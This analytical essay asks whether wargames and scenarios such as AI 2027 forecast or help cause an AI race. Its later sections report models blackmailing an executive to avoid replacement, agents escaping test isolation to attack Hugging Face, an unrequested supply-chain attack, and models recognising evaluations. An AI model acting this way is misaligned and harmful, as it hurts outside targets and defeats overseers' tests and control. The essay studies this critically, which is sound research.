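The phrase "in so many ways" weakens the claim. If the students had tried nearly every course the war could take, one of their games would have resembled the real war whatever happened, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Nimitz could have used the games as a forecast in 1941 only if he had known which of them to believe.

Some of these games pointed to defeat. The Diplomat's *Wargames Losing Is Learning Learning Is Winning* (2020) describes a 1933 game in which the American fleet lost so many ships and aircraft on its way to fight that the officer commanding the enemy declared an American victory impossible. The United States won the real war twelve years later, but the game may still have been right about the fleet of 1933, since the Navy had time to build a different one. Forecasts like this are hard to score because people can act on them and change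 the outcome.

Nobody can work out a proper success rate for the Naval War College's games now. One speaker in a Hoover Institution discussion says the records of some games have not survived, and that the Navy's war planners kept games in their files that the college didn't have. Nimitz, a graduate of the college, gave his famous verdict on the games to its students 15 years after winning the war.

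It is more plausible that the games were useful. Friedman (2018) argues in *Winning a Future War* that they made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to turning a navy of battleships into one built around aircraft carriers. The Hoover essay likewise emphasizes the officers trained by the games, many of whom first thought seriously about aircraft and submarines while playing. If so, the war resembled the games partly because the Navy fought it with the ships and ideas its officers had practiced with.

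### The SIGMA games and Vietnam

The Pentagon's SIGMA games of the 1960s have a better claim to predicting a war. The archive's record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964) describes a four-day game that April, with three teams of about 15 people. According to a Hoover Institution discussion, the first of that year's two games ended with the United States stuck in a war of several years, with more than 500,000 American soldiers in Southeast Asia. The actual number in Vietnam passed 500,000 in 1968.

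The newspaper article *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* describes a game in which General Earle Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam. In the game, Hanoi didn't give in to American bombing and sent more troops south. By the end, the Americans were still bombing and South Vietnam was in a worse state than ever. The Hoover Institution adds that the SIGMA games correctly predicted when the United States would begin its bombing campaign and land Marines at Da Nang.

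This is stronger evidence than Nimitz's remark. The forecast was definite, it came before the events, and some of the players badly wanted it to be wrong. But it may have come from the referees rather than the players. The game used free adjudication, in which referees use their judgment instead of fixed rules to decide what each move achieves. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force and an advocate of bombing, complained that the referees had misjudged its effects. Although he was wrong about the war, his complaint had some merit, because the referees had at least partly decided that the bombing would fail in the game. They may simply have held a sound opinion that they could have put in a memo without running a game. The dates are impressive, but some of the players were senior officials who helped make the real decisions, so they may have known which plans were under discussion.

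The number of other games also matters. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* (1965) says that games for senior officials usually took place three or four times a year, and that SIGMA II-65 was an extra one for lower-ranking people. At that rate, a decade would produce at least 30 games. If each had a 10% chance of closely resembling later events by luck, the chance that at least one of the 30 would do so is 96%. Journalists and historians singled out SIGMA after they knew how the war had gone. To find out whether the agency's games were good forecasts, someone would have to score all of them, including those about crises that never happened. Several of the reports are now declassified, so a historian could start with those.

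Ford, in *The US Decision To Go Big*, a CIA history, says that policymakers ignored war game results that didn't support their enthusiasm for bombing North Vietnam. Executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, did something similar after role-playing their competitors in a new market. Green recounts that they ignored the players' behavior because it was so unlike what they expected, and later found out, at some cost, that it had been accurate. People tend to retell such stories because the warning was right, while executives who sensibly ignore a misleading game have no reason to mention it.

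### A story from 2021 and the grading of AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests partly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story he posted online in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. It describes 2022 to 2026 year by year. Companies tune large language models to hold conversations, people find the chatbots fun but unreliable, spending and hype grow enormously, and by 2026 the age of the AI assistant has arrived. Much of this now looks very accurate.

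The story predicted some advances too late. It has AI matching human experts at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players by late 2022. Other parts are hard to score. Kokotajlo expected AI-powered propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological territories. Plenty of division online could count towards this prediction, but it is unclear how much of it AI caused.

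The story is also famous because its predictions did well, so it has the same selection problem as Shell and SIGMA. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of the same forecaster, because it became famous before anyone could know how accurate it would be.

A self-assessment of AI 2027 put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to closer to 75%. The scenario was published in April 2025 and has a superhuman coder arriving 23 months later, in March 2027. At 65% of the pace, that would take about 35 months, until March 2028. At 75%, it would take about 31 months, until November 2027. These dates are rough, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, and a slow start would delay that too.

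A score of 65% or 75% is respectable for a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast, and it isn't high enough to suggest that the authors cheated. But they decided which predictions to count, how to measure progress on each and how to combine them, and reasonable people could make all of those choices differently. Some of the evidence comes from outside, such as METR's measurements of the tasks AIs can complete, but outsiders can't easily check predictions about what happens inside a company, such as how much AI speeds up its research. It would help if someone who doubts the scenario graded it as well, using rules that both sides agreed on in advance.

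The grade applies only to the early, better-grounded part of *AI 2027*. It provides almost no evidence about whether an AI like Agent-4 would turn against its makers, because someone who expected the same progress but thought AI would stay under control would have received the same grade so far.

Intelligence Rising also has a mixed record. Its designers later found that the game's technology schedule, which they had deliberately rushed, was more accurate than their sincere estimates. This wasn't a success for role-play, because the players didn't produce the schedule. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that even after years of running the game, they were emotionally unprepared when such rapid progress appeared in a real product.

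The designers also failed to foresee how important start-ups would be. The companies in the game were giants such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, while most of the AI news in 2026 has been about OpenAI and Anthropic. The mistake was in the choice of roles, so playing more games with the same roles would not have corrected it.

### The games' patterns and the events of 2026

Besides the spying and the attacks by losing teams, the facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments in the game were slow and mostly reacted to events. Every team tried to collect researchers, computing power and data, and disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it. People who have played the game may feel that real events this year have matched it.

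In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what the simplest race models predict. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader can be careful and still win only if its lead is large enough.

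The events of the summer fit the games and scenarios less well. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic (2026), in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause after another agent got around its restrictions.

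That same month, Amodei published his call for a slower pace. *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (Yeni Şafak, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company, as Anthropic had committed to do. On September 25 the United States announced that it would set up a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue with it on advanced AI (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026).

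| Pattern in the exercises | What happened by early October 2026 | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Competition weakens companies' commitment to safety | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | Yes, though it did so openly |
| Cooperation comes only when governments impose it | Heads of rival companies called for a slower pace | Not so far, but they haven't agreed on a joint slowdown |
| Governments react late | The US–China channel came two months after the Hugging Face attack | Yes, but nearly any policy follows some event |
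| The losing side uses force | The US and China agreed to talk | No |
| AI agents outside human control attack computer systems (RAND) | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Partly |

The last row is the most striking, because RAND published the Robot Insurgency scenario the year before the incident. But RAND scripted the attack, and the players mostly argued over who was to blame. In the real case, OpenAI worked out within days of Hugging Face's announcement that its own agents were probably responsible, so people had little time to wonder whether China was behind it. The incident supports a finding from RAND's European exercises that governments depend on developers to tell them what has happened.

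The games differ most clearly from real companies when it comes to pauses. Players in a four-hour game have little reason to stop work for two weeks, because the other options on their turn sheet are less interesting. Real companies have lawyers, customers, insurers and employees who may quit, and a public failure can make a pause the sensible business decision. *AI 2027* is closer to reality, since OpenBrain at least votes on whether to slow down.

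This comparison could easily look better or worse depending on how each pattern is defined. Anthropic's decision counts as a hit if the pattern is that competition weakens safety, but as a miss if the pattern is that companies hide the weakening. The twelve patterns in the Intelligence Rising study are loose enough that most years would include examples of many of them. If each had a 60% chance of matching some event in a given year whether or not the game was realistic, about seven of the twelve would match by chance. Players could also have learned several of the patterns from the news during the years the games were played. Google employees protested against military work in 2018, and companies were already competing for chips and researchers well before the last of the 43 games in July 2024.

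Designers could produce much better evidence by writing down their forecasts before the event. The next exchange between the United States and China is due by November 2026. Before it takes place, several groups could act it out from the same briefing, choose an outcome from a published list and post their choices. A few ordinary forecasters could choose from the same list for comparison. One meeting wouldn't settle much, but twenty such tests would show whether role-play predicts AI diplomacy as well as it predicted the nurses' strike.

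## What does it show when AI systems are the players?

Testing a single rule change in an AI race game could take thousands of player hours, so researchers are tempted to let language models play instead. If the models choose roughly as presidents and ministers would, their games could show how leaders behave in a crisis. The games might also show how the models themselves behave, which matters now that companies let AI systems act with little supervision. This second use requires the models to act in real situations as they do in invented ones, even if they don't play presidents convincingly.

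### One model playing eight nations

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had one model at a time play all eight nations of an invented world. They tested five models, all now long out of date: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. A simulation lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a menu of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 then summarized the consequences. The researchers ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack, and a world with no opening crisis.

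Rivera and colleagues gave every action an escalation score. A peaceful step scored −2, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear strike 60, so it takes 30 peaceful steps to cancel out one nuclear strike. In the neutral world, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of 156%. (They report 256%, which is the final score as a percentage of the first.) GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. GPT-4-Base used them in about 7% of its actions, or roughly 20 times per simulation, and one reason it gave was "We have it! Let's use it."

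All the models also kept building up their armed forces, whatever the starting scenario. Rivera and colleagues call this an arms-race dynamic, but it is weaker evidence about real arms races than that name suggests, because the menu of actions encouraged buildups. It described a military buildup only as making a nation stronger, but included a warning that disarmament may weaken deterrence. Even in the neutral scenario, one nation was instructed to regain its historic borders by all available means. When the researchers removed the nations' goals, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions. But none of their changes to the instructions significantly affected the average escalation score, so the wording doesn't fully explain the models' behavior.

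Having eight copies of one model play eight nations is also a strange way to study rivalry. If the model has a slight tendency to arm, all eight nations share it, and each then sees the other seven arming.

### Models compared with experts

Rivera and colleagues had no human players, so they couldn't tell whether people would have escalated less in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI players with 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams advising the US president in a simulated crisis near Taiwan. In the first of two rounds, many small Chinese militia vessels confronted an American carrier group, and the teams set rules for using a new AI-controlled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The teams had 21 possible actions across the two rounds.

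GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately. In each game, the model wrote a discussion among six imaginary advisers and then their decisions. The researchers ran 80 games for each version of the set-up.

There was no statistically significant difference between GPT-3.5 and the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts on fewer actions. These counts may overstate the resemblance, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. The models weren't consistently more aggressive than the experts. In the first round they were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets.

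Teams of human experts that began with de-escalation were less likely than the models to take aggressive action in the second round. The rate was 65% for the human teams, 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o.

The strongest evidence against using AI models to play government ministers is that the personalities of the simulated advisers made no significant difference to the models' decisions. Lamparth and colleagues described all the advisers as strict pacifists in some games and as aggressive sociopaths in others. The advisers also hardly ever disagreed, even when the researchers told the models that the players had to reach agreement through discussion. Running 80 games with these models is therefore closer to asking one player 80 times than to asking 80 different teams. In RAND's exercises about AI, by contrast, the arguments between officials were much of what made the sessions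 useful.

Small choices by the researchers changed how aggressive the models were. Longer discussions among the imaginary advisers led to more aggressive decisions. Adding the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. Lamparth and colleagues chose the length of the discussions after seeing its effects, so some of the models' resemblance to human teams may come from that choice.

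### Payne's nuclear crises

These models are old, and newer ones reason far better. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The model could choose from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Eight were concessions.

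Payne reports that players used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and that no model ever made a concession. The press took this as a discovery about AI. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne calling the models "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold." Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* mentions that the study had not been peer reviewed. War on the Rocks' commentary *When the world's at stake* credits Payne with more caution than most of the headlines showed.

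The rules explain much of the escalation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so conceding meant losing territory. A side that got far enough ahead won outright. Threats to destroy cities counted for less until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which made it worthwhile to use one early. The models could see territory changing hands, though not the numbers behind the menu of actions.

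Payne's instructions also discouraged concessions. In one scenario, he told the models that an enemy strike was imminent and that success required "decisive nuclear action." In another, he said that backing down would make their allies defect. A model that follows instructions would avoid concessions in such a game even if it would make them elsewhere, so the lack of concessions is weak evidence that the models avoid compromise in general.

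For the 95% figure, Payne counts every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike as nuclear use, but two of the options above that level are threats. The figure could therefore include games in which a model threatened to destroy cities but fired nothing.

Payne also built in accidents, which sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2, although Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's totals count these accidents as the model's own behavior.

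The differences between the models are more informative, because they all played under the same rules. In a scenario about keeping allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini were threatening each other's cities within 16 turns. So escalation wasn't inevitable, even though the rules made it attractive.

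Deadlines seemed to matter even more. These are the results of the games between different models:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 lost all three of its open-ended games against Claude and won all three that had a deadline. If its three wins had fallen at random among the six games, they would all have landed on the deadline games one time in 20. This suggests that the deadline mattered, but Payne acknowledges that the deadline scenarios differed in other ways. For example, two of them told the models that their country or government faced destruction. To isolate the effect of the deadline, he would have to run the same scenario with and without one.

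If the deadline did cause the change, good behavior in one invented situation is a poor guarantee of good behavior in another. Someone who had watched only the open-ended games would have badly misjudged GPT-5.2 as a dove.

Payne had no human players for comparison. People might also use nuclear weapons freely in a game where doing so wins territory and no one mourns the dead.

### An AI that played Russia

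In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had an AI play Russia against 15 NATO defense attachés and senior military representatives. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) identifies the AI as ChatGPT 4.0. The game began with a Russian drilling platform anchoring in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort, and its five turns covered about a day. The AI wrote its own moves instead of picking them from a fixed menu.

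The AI never went as far as open conflict. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged media footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The allies then disagreed about whether to keep pushing and risk losing the public argument.

The attachés and outside experts on Russia recognized the gradual pressure and the deniable moves, but they found this Russia too rational. It made no nuclear threats, sent no personal messages between leaders, and never reacted out of proportion to NATO's actions. Wolfe traces the restraint partly to the institute's instructions, which penalized escalation, and partly to language models' tendency to give measured, consensus-style answers.

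The models escalated under Payne's rules, which rewarded escalation, while the AI held back under the institute's, which penalized it. The models and scenarios also differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is a reason to hesitate before treating either result as how AI naturally behaves.

The exercise also shows that AI players are useful at present for inventing moves, even if they don't predict Russia correctly. If an AI player invents a legal claim that splits an alliance, NATO can prepare an answer, even if the real Kremlin would never think of the claim. Bartels calls this use an innovation game.

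### When a model is also the referee

*Shall We Play a Game?*, by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, reviews 100 works on AI in wargames published between 2020 and 2025. It sorts games by how much freedom the players and the referee have. Chess and Payne's game give both little freedom, while a role-play exercise like Intelligence Rising gives both plenty. The review found that few researchers had tried to automate games this open, even though language models have made it possible. It also warns that in early experiments, off-the-shelf models showed brittle reasoning, made up facts and broke rules.

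Fully automating an AI race exercise would create another problem, which running more games couldn't fix. Suppose a model has learned from its training text to predict that threats usually work. It would make threats when playing and rule them successful when refereeing. The results would then be consistent across games, but they would be evidence only of the model's bias. Payne's scoring rules may be unrealistic, but critics can at least read them and object.

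### Blackmail in an invented company

No government has put a language model in command of a nuclear arsenal, so how a model acts as a head of state is little evidence of how it behaves in the jobs it actually does. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models from several developers in a more ordinary setting, doing office work at an invented company with access to its email. In the best-known scenario, a model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Some models then threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive dropped the plan.

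The researchers had deliberately closed off most of the harmless ways to avoid replacement to see whether the models could resort to blackmail. They reported that they knew of no such behavior in real use. The blackmail rate in the study is therefore poor evidence of how often models would resort to blackmail in real offices.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues object to conclusions drawn from this sort of research. They compare it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when enthusiastic researchers based large claims on a few striking anecdotes. They argue that people who study "scheming" AI make similar mistakes by relying on contrived situations, often leaving out control conditions, and describing the results in words that already assume a mind with plans.

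Contrived scenarios can invite role-play. In a story about an assistant that is about to lose its job, an email about an affair has no obvious purpose except blackmail. A model that has learned to continue all kinds of text, including thrillers and stories about rebellious computers, may simply write the next scene. On this view, a blackmail threat shows that the model recognized the genre, and someone who concludes that it wants to survive is making the mistake Yudkowsky described of treating an invented event as an observation.

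But Anthropic's researchers wrote only the situation, and the model produced the threat, much as the rules produced the pattern on Schelling's checkerboard. The threat is therefore real model behavior, observed under artificial conditions, whereas Agent-4's plot in *AI 2027* is invented.

When a model blackmails someone in a simulation, the result shows that it can find compromising information, see how to use it and write an effective threat. It also shows that the model is disposed to do so when certain cues are present. Calling the behavior role-play offers an explanation for that disposition but doesn't remove it. The role-play can cause real harm if the model has access to a working email account, because it sends the same message whether or not it is playing a part.

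The role-play objection is stronger against claims about how often models blackmail and why. If the blackmail depends on many suggestive clues, it should be rare in offices without them. The threat alone also doesn't show that the model values its own survival. The obvious control is to rerun the scenario without the planned replacement and see whether the threats stop.

### Models that recognize a test

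Capable models can often tell when they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use far better than chance. This can bias results in either direction, depending on how a model behaves once it recognizes the test.

Suppose a model recognizes 80% of tests. If it behaves perfectly in those and does something harmful 10% of the time otherwise, the tests will show a rate of 2%, a fifth of the true figure. Suppose instead that it treats a recognized test as a story and plays the villain half the time, but does harm in only 1% of the situations it takes to be real. The tests will then show a rate of about 40%, 40 times the true figure. Researchers can't tell from the test result alone which of these models they have.

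Some evidence suggests that models misbehave even when they don't take a scenario for fiction. In Anthropic's study, Claude used blackmail much more often in runs where it stated that the situation was real than in runs where it stated that it was a test. But the researchers didn't control which statement Claude made, so something else about a run, such as how closely the model had read the emails, could have affected both the statement and the blackmail.

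Rivera and colleagues had tested more directly whether models became violent because they thought nothing was at stake. They normally told the models that their actions would have real consequences, but in one variation they added that the game was purely a simulation with no effect on human lives. If thinking nothing was at stake made the models violent, this reminder should have made them more so. The average escalation score did not change significantly, and GPT-3.5 may even have become less violent. But those models were much weaker than today's, and they may have treated a game with nations called Purple and Orange as a game whatever the researchers told them.

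### Simulated attacks and a real one

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. Until then, people who dismissed harmful behavior in tests could point out that it had stayed in tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behavior, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

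In September the UK AI Security Institute reported similar behavior in a simulation. The institute tested OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release, with the company's filters against hacking switched off (The Next Web, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*). In 29.2% of the runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches people's systems by tampering with software they rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

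Astra completed such attacks at more than four times Sol's rate, but Sol may have tried just as often and failed. Counting attempts separately from completed attacks would show whether Astra, the newer model, is more inclined to attack or only better at it. Either would put targets at greater risk, but the two call for different remedies.

The Hugging Face attack settles one version of the "it was only a story" objection. The agents were taking a test, but they broke into a real company, so a test can cause real harm. If an agent's actions can reach real systems, its developers can't rely on the fictional frame to contain the damage. They also can't count on the agent to behave better when the stakes are real, because it may misjudge whether they are.

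A narrower version of the objection is still plausible. Agents might attack outside systems only during hacking tests, where breaking in is the skill being measured. The incident fits this view rather well, since METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. That motive is tied to the test and is very different from Agent-4's. The incident therefore gives only modest support to the view that AIs will seek power for its own sake.

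In some runs in July, the UK institute gave agents live internet access. This removes one artificial feature of such tests, because a system that an agent contacts may belong to a real organization. The test still differs from ordinary work, because an evaluator designed the task to bring out a particular behavior, and the agent may recognize this.

The 29.2% is how often Astra attacked when the filters were off and it had an opportunity to attack. Most real sessions lack at least one of those conditions, so the figure also doesn't predict how often Astra will attack someone in daily use. If it did, 10,000 customer sessions a day would lead to 2,920 attacks a day, and the victims would surely notice. The 700 agents at Hugging Face don't supply a rate either, because they were exchanging messages, which makes them closer to one observation than to 700.

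In both cases, agents attacked systems that were not part of their assignment, which is what worried the researchers who ran the earlier tests. This resemblance makes it much harder to maintain that simulations produce behavior with no real-world counterpart. But only one dramatic incident matches one alarming test, and people noticed the match because both were alarming. A proper comparison would also include simulations whose predictions never came true.

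AI companies could make that comparison with their own records. They could sample ordinary sessions in which an agent came across a system outside its task that it could attack, and count how often it attacked. Then they could run the same model in simulated versions of those sessions, with the same filters on. If the simulated rate were 100 times the real one, evaluators would know roughly how much to discount the results of the next test. If the rates were about equal, there would be very little difference for role-play to explain.

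## Can stories and games help cause the race they describe?

A forecast of an AI race can affect whether one happens, because the people it describes can read it. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that comes true because people act on it. One of his examples was a sound bank that fails because depositors hear it is failing and rush to withdraw their money.

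An AI race can start the same way if it is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other. In the version worked out earlier, with a 40% chance of shared disaster, holding back is the better choice if you think your rival is more likely than not to hold back too. An official who thinks the rival has a 60% chance of holding back should therefore do the same. If a story about a ruthless rival lowers that estimate to 40%, racing becomes the better choice, although neither the rival nor the technology has changed. The rival then sees a real race starting and has good reason to join it, which makes the story look like an accurate forecast.

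A famous story may do more to cause a race than a secret memo, because each side also has to guess what the other believes. If American officials know their Chinese counterparts have read that America will never slow down, they have a reason to expect China to race.

A story about the rival's intentions doesn't affect the decision to race when the shared danger is so low that racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A warning can also prevent what it predicts by frightening people into avoiding it.

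### The argument over race rhetoric

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of talking about an AI race as well as the risks of having one. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict would become more likely. They also considered what AI researchers could do about this, and how to describe the rush to build AI in ways that encourage cooperation.

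They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes. Companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. The main counterargument is that if a race is under way, people who refuse to describe it will be unprepared for it. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania, treats the race as a real problem and examines how to manage it. Its contributors argue that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. They propose alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses, and designing such an arrangement requires discussing the rivalry it is meant to contain.

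A reassuring story can also do harm. It may persuade a player to hold back while the rival races, which is the worst result for that player in the stag hunt.

Both sides of this argument can be right, because "race" covers several claims. One is that American and Chinese companies compete, which is easy to support. Two others are that their governments can't stop and that the winner will dominate the world forever. These two are much harder to support, and they are mostly what makes restraint look foolish.

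### How the race story spread in Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies used the story of a race with China. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies like facial recognition would help Chinese competitors. OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every request, including looser copyright rules for training data.

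Companies that profit from a claim may still be right about it. China's actions are a better test, and the evidence there is mixed. China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for the technology, focuses on using AI across the economy and doesn't mention AGI, though a published plan wouldn't reveal a secret project. The government also had not made a concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state-led AGI project would need. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Their companies spend a fraction of what American companies do, but that could reflect a shortage of chips and money as much as a lack of interest.

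The article has one direct example of race talk affecting the other side. The Action Plan opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. At a meeting in Shanghai just after its release, a Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark relayed by an American researcher, but it describes well how American rhetoric weakened the Chinese who favored restraint.

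Ó hÉigeartaigh now calls the idea of a race toward decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. The article's author co-wrote the underlying research with him, so the article isn't independent confirmation of this view. The rhetoric hasn't ruled out cooperation, since the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI.

### Invasion novels and nuclear films

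Fiction has influenced security policy before, though often less than the popular version of the story claims.

In 1871, the year Germany defeated France, a British magazine published "The Battle of Dorking," a story in which German-speaking invaders crush an unprepared Britain. George Chesney, an army engineer who wanted military reform, wrote it anonymously. The story was a sensation, and the prime minister, William Gladstone, complained that such alarmism made the country look ridiculous abroad. But Gladstone's government had begun its main army reforms before the story appeared, so the story didn't prompt them.

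William Le Queux, a popular novelist, had a clearer effect. His book "The Invasion of 1910" ran in the Daily Mail in 1906, and the paper's owner had the invaders' route changed to pass through towns where he hoped to sell more copies. Le Queux followed it with "Spies of the Kaiser" in 1909. Readers sent him reports of suspicious Germans, and he passed them to James Edmonds, who ran a small counterintelligence section at the War Office. Christopher Andrew's official history of MI5, "The Defence of the Realm" (2009), describes how Edmonds used reports from the public to persuade a government committee that Germany had an extensive spy network in Britain. Edmonds received 5 reports in 1907 and 47 in 1908. The committee's work led to the Secret Service Bureau, founded in October 1909, which later became MI5 and MI6.

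The German navy had a few agents in Britain, but the extensive network didn't exist. People who have just read about spies will report more of them whether or not there are more, so the rise in reports from 5 to 47 was almost no evidence of a network (its likelihood ratio was close to 1). Le Queux's stories helped turn fictional evidence into official evidence and pushed Britain toward rivalry with Germany, though MI5 was also created because the armed forces wanted better intelligence about the German navy.

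Two American films of 1983 pushed mostly toward caution. In *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Fred Kaplan recounts in "Dark Territory" (2016) that Ronald Reagan watched it that June and asked his top general, John Vessey, whether such a break-in could happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on protecting government computers. The film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist, and through the film Reagan heard a warning that Ware had been giving since 1967. The directive addressed break-ins but not the film's larger warning, about letting a machine control nuclear weapons.

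*The Day After* showed a nuclear attack on Kansas to an audience of about 100 million. Reagan saw it in advance and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and left him "greatly depressed." The director has denied a popular story that Reagan later sent him a telegram crediting the film with a part in the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Reagan had already proposed eliminating those missiles in 1981, two years before the film. He concluded in his diary entry both that there must never be a nuclear war and that America needed a strong deterrent, so even this film didn't influence him in only one direction.

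As with Shell and the oil crisis, people remember the successes and forget the novels and films that changed nothing. Official planning scenarios may have more influence than fiction, because governments build institutions around them. Montgomery and Nelson relay Nancy Kanwisher's argument that scenarios of a surprise nuclear attack led planners to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert and design decision-making for speed. Both measures made an accidental launch more likely. Planners also had to act quickly because missiles had short flight times, so the scenarios were not the only cause.

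### How politicians read AI 2027

JD Vance, the American vice president, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going and Americans could end up enslaved to Chinese AI.

Vance's answer fits the stag hunt, since he doubted that the rival would hold back but didn't deny the danger. That doubt was already common in Washington, so he may not have got it from the scenario. Still, his answer shows that someone can read a story in which racing kills nearly everyone and see a strong case for racing.

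The scenario gives readers reasons both to hold back and to race. It makes the shared danger look larger, which favors restraint, but it also portrays China as a determined rival that steals American technology and stays two months behind, which favors racing. Suppose an official starts out thinking that a race has a 30% chance of disaster and that China is 80% likely to hold back. In the stag hunt, that official should hold back, but only just. If the story halves the official's trust in China to 40% and raises the estimated chance of disaster to 40%, the official should race. If it raises that estimate to 70% instead, the official should still hold back, because at that level of danger a 14% chance that China holds back is enough.

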